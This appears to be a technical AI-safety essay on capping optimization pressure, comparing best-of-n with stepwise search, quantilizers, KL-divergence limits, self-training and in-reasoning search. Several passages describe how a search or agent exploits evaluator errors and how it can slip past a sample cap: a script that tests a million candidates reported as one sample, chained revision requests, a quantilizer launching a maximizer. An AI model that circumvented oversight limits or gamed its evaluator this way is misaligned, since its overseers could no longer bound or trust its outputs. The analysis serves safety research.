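In Joo and Klabjan's results, ordinary beam search gained on best-of-n in final accuracy as the budget grew, whereas Yu and colleagues found that guided search lost ground in coverage. With a budget of 16, best-of-n beat beam search in six of eight comparisons, lost one and tied one. With a budget of 64, it won three and lost four. Beam search improved in all eight comparisons when the budget quadrupled, while best-of-n improved in six, stayed level in one and declined in one.

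The choice of measure explains part of this. A wide beam can contain the right answer for fewer problems than independent sampling does, yet its top-ranked answer can still be better. How a search uses its extra draws also seems to matter. Joo and Klabjan widened the beam but still drew four candidates per surviving prefix, so each step kept the same fraction of candidates as before. When Yu and colleagues instead drew more candidates and still kept only eight, coverage stopped improving or fell. Botta and colleagues selected line by line, keeping one candidate each time, and their results also declined as they drew more candidates.

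These studies differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion, but their results fit the analysis of maximization. Drawing more samples seems safe when the extra samples are used to keep more alternatives. If they are all candidates for the same place, the evaluator has more chances to choose one it has scored too highly.

### Errors exploited per draw and per bit

Gao and colleagues showed in 2022 that best-of-n also over-optimizes. In more recent theory, which Joo and Klabjan review, true quality likewise rises and then falls as the number of samples grows. Stepwise search applies the same selection pressure many times within one output. Whether it also exploits the evaluator's errors faster matters to the dispute over sample caps. The answer depends on whether one measures speed per draw or per bit of selection.

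A small model makes the difference visible. Let an output have 20 steps. Each adds an amount of true quality that varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the evaluator adds an independent error of the same size, both normally distributed. The score of a prefix is the sum over its steps. Best-of-16 at every step and best-of-16 over whole outputs each take 320 step draws, with these average results:

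| | Whole outputs | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| True quality gained | 5.6 | 25.0 |
| Evaluator error gained | 5.6 | 25.0 |
| KL divergence from the base model | 1.8 nats | 36.7 nats |

Per draw, stepwise search exploits the evaluator's errors and gains true quality both about 4.5 times as fast as whole-output search, so the exploitation doesn't make it worse off. Whole-output search would need roughly 400 trillion outputs to reach the same score. By then it would have moved about 33 nats from the base model and gained the same mixture of quality and error. Per bit of divergence from the base model, the two methods gain quality and error at nearly the same rates.

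In this model, step scores are as reliable as scores for whole outputs, but with learned evaluators they are not. Giannone and colleagues found that early scores are overconfident, and that a search that prunes on them takes on more error per bit of selection than one that waits for finished outputs. Joo and Klabjan cite a 2025 study by Cinquin and colleagues in which PRM-guided tree search did worse than best-of-n, and the gap widened with search depth. This would be expected if errors in step scores accumulate faster than the quality gained by selecting on them.

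By contrast, in the per-problem results of Golowich and colleagues, SMC was usually at least as accurate as best-of-n when both used the same PRM and a budget of 32. In those cases, SMC gained enough true quality to offset any PRM errors it exploited.

The experiments don't establish that stepwise search exploits the evaluator's errors faster, either per draw or per bit. Accuracy alone can't show it per draw, because a search may gain error and quality together, as in the model. Showing it per bit would require comparing true quality at the same KL divergence, but the experiments compare methods at the same number of samples, particles or finished paths. Two methods with a budget of 32 can differ in bits as much as the two columns of the last table. Lower accuracy for the stepwise method may therefore mean that its evaluator is worse at judging prefixes, or only that the method has optimized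 much harder against the same flaws.

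## What a limit on optimization would have to count

A cap on finished samples doesn't count selection among partial outputs, so repairing it means counting something else. The obvious alternatives give very different totals for the same search. They also have to account for selection that happens before the count starts or within a single sample.

### Best-of-4 at fifty steps

Take an output of 50 steps. One system draws four complete outputs and keeps the best. Another draws four candidates for each step, keeps the best one and moves on. They generate the same amount of text:

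| | Best of 4 whole outputs | Best of 4 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Step draws | 200 | 200 |
| Finished outputs | 4 | 1 |
| Largest possible increase in an output's probability | 4 times | 4^50, or about 10^30 times |
| Largest possible KL divergence | 0.64 nats | 31.8 nats |

The best-of-n formula gives a divergence of ln 4 − 3/4, or 0.636 nats, for each choice among four candidates. Divergences add across steps, so fifty choices can reach 31.8 nats. Best-of-n over whole outputs would need n ≈ 1.8 × 10^14 to reach the same total by this formula.

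These figures are upper bounds, and the actual divergence can be far smaller. If the evaluator scores at random, the result is an ordinary draw from the base model. If the base model would write 40 of the 50 steps the same way every time, only the other 10 choices matter, and the bound falls to 6.4 nats. If every step is equally likely to be good or bad, best-of-4 gets a good one with probability 15/16, and the divergence over all 50 steps is 23.0 nats.

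A high ceiling does not predict harm either. Suppose the base model produces a harmful output about once in a million attempts, and the evaluator scores the steps that lead to it highest. If the harm depends on one step with a probability of one in a million, best-of-4 raises this to about four in a million. If it takes twenty particular steps, each with probability 1/2, best-of-4 raises the probability of each to 15/16, and 28% of runs end in the harmful output. If the evaluator scored those twenty steps lowest, the harmful output would be almost impossible, because all four candidates would have to be harmful at every one of the twenty steps. The ceiling is 4^50 in all these cases. With a ceiling that high, counting draws no longer guarantees anything, and safety depends on what the evaluator rewards.

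### Quantilizing one decision after another

The same multiplication happens when a quantilizer makes many decisions. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of actions makes no single action more than ten times as likely as the base distribution does. Over ten decisions, it can make a sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely.

Suppose a human bookkeeper moves money to a certain outside account on one day in ten, independently of other days, and that harm results only if this happens ten days in a row. The human does that in one of every ten billion ten-day periods. An agent that quantilizes over the human's behaviour every morning, with a utility function that happens to rank the transfer first, does it in every ten-day period without ever breaking its daily guarantee.

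The multiplication matters only when harm comes from a combination of actions. If each transfer did its damage regardless of the others, the daily bounds would add, and the expected total damage would be at most ten times the human's. A limit on optimization therefore has to treat a linked series of decisions as one output, while answers to unrelated prompts can each have their own allowance.

Taylor's paper identified repeated games as a weakness of ordinary quantilizers, and MIRI's summary leaves open whether some variant could fix it. The natural variant quantilizes once, over whole *policies*, which are rules that determine what the agent does in every situation. An agent that picks from the top 10% of ten-day policies is at most ten times as likely as the human to make all ten transfers, so it makes them at most once in a billion ten-day periods.

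But the base distribution over policies must be chosen carefully. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers agents whose observed reward is false in some states, as it would be with a broken sensor. Sampling at random from high-reward policies fails there, because many of them may get their reward from the same state. If 990 of the 1,000 highest-reward policies go to the state with the broken sensor, a random pick will go there 99% of the time. The paper's agent therefore samples from policies that get their reward from different states. It also favours policies with larger *value support*, roughly the number of states that supply their reward, since these are better at avoiding corrupt states. The paper proves a limit on how much reward such an agent loses on average, for environments where a policy's long-run reward doesn't depend on where it starts.

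Another option is to limit how often the agent visits each state. If harm depends only on the states visited, and the agent visits no state more than t times as often as the human would, expected harm is at most t times the human's. When the environment is known and has few states, linear programming can find the most useful policy under this limit with little computation. In the bookkeeping example, the state has to include the number of transfers so far. In ordinary text, the state may have to include the whole prefix, in which case the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the text.

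Whole-policy quantilizing also gives up most of the usefulness. Picking from the top 10% of policies gives 3.3 bits of selection, however many decisions the policy covers. Over fifty decisions, that is the same guarantee as discarding only the worst 4.5% of actions each time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post that builds on Taylor's paper, raises a similar objection to quantilizers in general. Using the example of a quantilizer that samples from a model of human text, it concludes that sampling is an inefficient way to gain a few bits compared with training a bigger model. It also argues that any gain in power brings a matching gain in danger, since rarer samples include more extreme characters, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant and well-meaning biologist. One commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of AI system when the training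 data are safe and mild filtering is enough, and were never meant to be safer than the model they sample from.

### Five possible limits

The two best-of-4 systems give these readings under five possible limits:

| What the limit counts | Whole outputs | Step by step | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete samples | 4 | 1 | All selection among prefixes |
| Step draws | 200 | 200 | How the searcher uses the draws |
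| Evaluator calls | 4 | 200 | Calls that judge many candidates at once |
| Sum of log2(candidates) | 2 bits | 100 bits | Direct changes to token probabilities |
| KL divergence | up to 0.64 nats | up to 31.8 nats | Rare but extreme outputs |

**Complete samples** are the easiest to count. If all selection is among whole outputs, a cap on them limits how much selection can raise any output's probability, and the searcher loses whatever further samples would have gained. The cap doesn't restrict a stepwise search, which can run in full even when only one complete sample is allowed.

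**Step draws** are almost as easy to measure, since a developer only has to count the tokens the model generates. A cap on them does limit stepwise search. To return a given 50-step output after 200 draws, the searcher must have drawn its steps in order among those draws. There are about 4.5 × 10^47 ways to pick 50 draws out of 200, and the chance that any given pick matches the output is at most the output's base probability. The search can therefore multiply that probability by at most 4.5 × 10^47. This bound is higher than 4^50, the bound for exactly four draws per step, because the searcher may use more than four draws on a difficult step.

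The problem is that a useful cap on draws would have to be very tight. For this bound to guarantee that an output's probability rises by a factor of at most 1,024, the searcher could make only 51 draws, one more than the output needs. That cap would forbid even a second complete sample, although adding one could at most double an output's probability.

Counting **evaluator calls** would limit optimization more directly. If all selection goes through an evaluator that answers yes or no, ten calls can produce at most 1,024 different sequences of answers. If the answers were fixed in advance, they would tell the searcher nothing about the outputs, and it would return an ordinary base-model output. Ten calls can therefore raise an output's probability by a factor of at most 1,024, whether the evaluator sees prefixes or whole outputs.

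A developer can log calls to the evaluator if it is a separate program. But a graded score conveys more information than a yes-or-no answer, and some evaluators, such as Mudgal and colleagues' token scorer, judge many candidates in one call. A cap on calls also discourages checks that people want, because a filter that screens unfinished text for dangerous content is a process evaluator too, and its calls would count toward the same cap.

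**The sum of log2(candidates)** adds up the most bits of selection that each choice could supply. Choosing among n candidates multiplies a step's probability by at most n, so under a budget of B bits, the probability of a whole output can rise by a factor of at most 2^B. The developer has to log each selection point and the maximum number of candidates the search may consider there, including any it reaches by backtracking. Logging only the number drawn can undercount the selection. For example, redrawing a coin flip until it comes up heads exerts one bit of selection, but the base-2 logarithm of the number of draws averages only 0.73 bits.

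A ten-bit budget would allow best-of-1,024 over whole outputs or best-of-2 at ten of the fifty steps. The stepwise version takes 60 step draws instead of 51,200, so stepwise search still saves computation under this limit but no longer gets a looser guarantee. It also becomes somewhat less useful, because the budget counts the largest possible effect of each choice. Ten choices between two candidates can produce a divergence of at most 2.8 bits, compared with 8.6 bits for one choice among 1,024.

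A limit that counts candidates can far overstate how much a method that aims at fair sampling changes the outputs. It would count 80 bits for a particle search with sixteen particles and twenty steps. But if one output in 48 is a success and the search samples fairly from the successes, it makes none of them more than 48 times as likely, which is 5.6 bits. The same limit would count zero bits for a system that changes the next-token probabilities directly, because it draws only one candidate per step, yet this kind of control moved the outputs by 14.5 bits in the toy task from the comparison of search methods.

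**KL divergence** applies to every method, including direct control of token probabilities, because it compares the outputs with the base model's. But it bounds only an average. A limit of 0.64 nats, the ceiling for best-of-4 over whole outputs, would by itself permit a harm with a base rate of one in a million to occur in 6.3% of outputs, whereas best-of-4 can raise that rate to at most four in a million. To protect against rare harms, a limit has to apply to the largest increase in any output's probability, which nobody can measure from a sample of ordinary outputs.

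The divergence is also hard to measure directly, because a language model has too many possible outputs to compare one by one. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate for best-of-n that uses only n and the base model's probability ε of the output it selected:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\left[\ln n + (n-1)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \frac{n-1}{n}\right] + \left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right]\ln\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

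The estimate is conjectured never to be too low on average, and the results of tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical tests were consistent with this. Because divergences add across steps, a monitor can apply the estimate to each step's choice and sum the results. For best-of-4 selection on each of fifty coin flips, the estimate totals 25.0 nats, compared with a true value of 23.0 and 31.8 from the simple formula.

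When a search redraws each step until it passes, Beirami and colleagues' method of estimating divergence from the number of draws works if a monitor applies it to each step separately and adds up the estimates. For twenty coin flips, the total averages 13.9 nats, the correct value. The monitor has to keep a separate record for every step, and the method assumes a yes-or-no evaluator and no backtracking.

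How much a divergence limit reduces usefulness depends on the search method. Beirami and colleagues find that, for the same divergence, best-of-n gives a better win rate than redrawing whole outputs until one passes a threshold, but redrawing raises the reward faster for the same computation. A limit on computation and a limit on divergence would therefore push developers towards different methods. Beirami and colleagues leave open how to design a method that does well on reward, computation and divergence together.

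### Training on selected outputs

All five limits count only what happens after the system begins an answer. But a developer can do much of the selecting earlier, by repeatedly training the model on the winners of best-of-n. With perfect training, k rounds match best-of-n^k from the original model.

Sessa and colleagues tested this on a model that summarizes text. When they trained it to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 from a fixed starting model, the reward soon levelled off, earliest for best-of-4. When they instead used best-of-2 or best-of-4 and replaced the reference model with the newly trained one every 1,000 training steps, the reward kept rising. At the same KL divergence from the original model, both approaches reached essentially the same reward. Repeating the selection therefore removed the plateau without making selection more efficient per nat of KL divergence.

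Ten rounds of best-of-2 take 20 draws for each prompt in training instead of 1,024, because each round builds on the previous round's gains, just as a stepwise search builds on a good prefix.

A limit on divergence can catch this, but only if the developer always measures from the original model. After a perfect round of best-of-2, the new model is at most 0.19 nats from its predecessor. Over ten rounds these distances add up to 1.9 nats, but the tenth model can be 5.9 nats from the original, so comparing each release only with the previous one would miss two thirds of the divergence.

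Real training can also go further than best-of-n^k, because models generalize. The toy task has twenty steps, each good with probability 1/2. Suppose the model can learn only one number, the probability of a good step. The better of two outputs averages 11.25 good steps, so training on those winners raises that probability to about 56%. This makes a perfect output more than ten times as likely, while best-of-2 selection alone can at most double its probability. After ten rounds, the model averages about 19.7 good steps, compared with 16.9 for best-of-1,024, and is about 12 nats from the original model. The factor-n bound applies only to selected outputs, and a model trained on them can produce outputs that were never sampled.

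As with process evaluators, training has no such advantage when good outputs have nothing in common, as in the hidden-string task.

Two commenters on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested this kind of training as an improvement to quantilizers. One proposed training a student model on filtered outputs to avoid having to draw many samples. The other described a model that aims for rewards in, say, the top 5% of its training data and then gets its own outputs as new training data, so the target keeps rising. If each round's outputs replaced the old data entirely, five perfect rounds would reach the top one in 3.2 million of the original distribution. The post's author thought this was better than asking directly for superhuman work, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous model.

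### Search inside a single sample

Selection can also happen within one output. A *reasoning model* writes out its thinking, where it can propose an idea, test it, drop it and try another before it answers. Only the final answer counts as a finished sample.

Suppose each idea has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, the model can recognize a right one, and trying an idea takes 100 tokens. A model that answers with its first idea is right 0.1% of the time. With 10,000 tokens for reasoning, it can try 100 ideas and is right 9% of the time. With about 100,000 tokens, it is right 63% of the time, so a cap of one sample still allows as much selection as best-of-1,024 over immediate answers. If the model can also judge unfinished ideas and improve them piece by piece, the search takes far fewer tokens.

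A token limit restricts the search a model does while reasoning, but the more selective counts miss it. The model evaluates its own candidates, so there are no separate evaluator calls to log. Counting the candidates would require reading the reasoning and deciding where one idea ends and the next begins. Even the divergence from the base model is zero if the base model is the reasoning model itself, because a single sample is drawn and nothing is selected afterwards.

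The factor-n bound still holds for such a model, but the internal search has already raised the rate of harm that the bound multiplies by n. A developer therefore has to measure that rate with the same amount of reasoning the system will be allowed in deployment, and measure it again after raising the token limit.

An agent that can run programs can also get around a limit on samples by writing a script that tests a million candidates and reporting the winner as one sample. MIRI discusses a related worry, that an agent content with "good enough" results might build a maximizer to get them. A quantilizer can avoid this if its base distribution gives such delegation a very low probability. If the base probability of launching a search is one in a million, a 0.01-quantilizer launches one with probability at most one in ten thousand. A quantilizer has no such protection if the base model routinely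 runs optimization programs.

### Where a cap on samples still works

Defenders of the cap can reply that these objections all change the conditions under which the bound was proved. If the evaluator scores only finished outputs and the base model stays fixed, n draws cannot make any output more than n times as likely. A developer who controls both the generator and the evaluator could enforce both conditions by scoring each output once, after it is finished, and never training on the selected outputs.

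The draws must also be independent of earlier scores. Suppose a searcher in the toy task starts with a complete output that has ten bad steps. It uses the base model to rewrite one randomly chosen step, scores the whole new output, and keeps the change if the score improves. Repeating this produces twenty good steps after about 117 scored outputs on average, while independent sampling takes about a million. The evaluator still scores only finished outputs and the base model hasn't changed, but each attempt starts from the best previous one. This shortcut depends on partial credit, as does using rollouts to choose steps.

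Asking a model to revise its best answer so far is such a search, and so is asking it to continue a chosen beginning. The second lets a customer with their own evaluator select step by step, even if the provider counts every response as one complete sample. To make the cap hold, a provider would have to prevent both kinds of request, or count a chain of related requests as one search and limit its bits.

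On present evidence, using only independent whole outputs is a moderate disadvantage, because stepwise search saved at most a few bits in the mathematics experiments. The disadvantage will grow if process evaluators improve, because a developer who keeps to the cap will then give up a larger saving.
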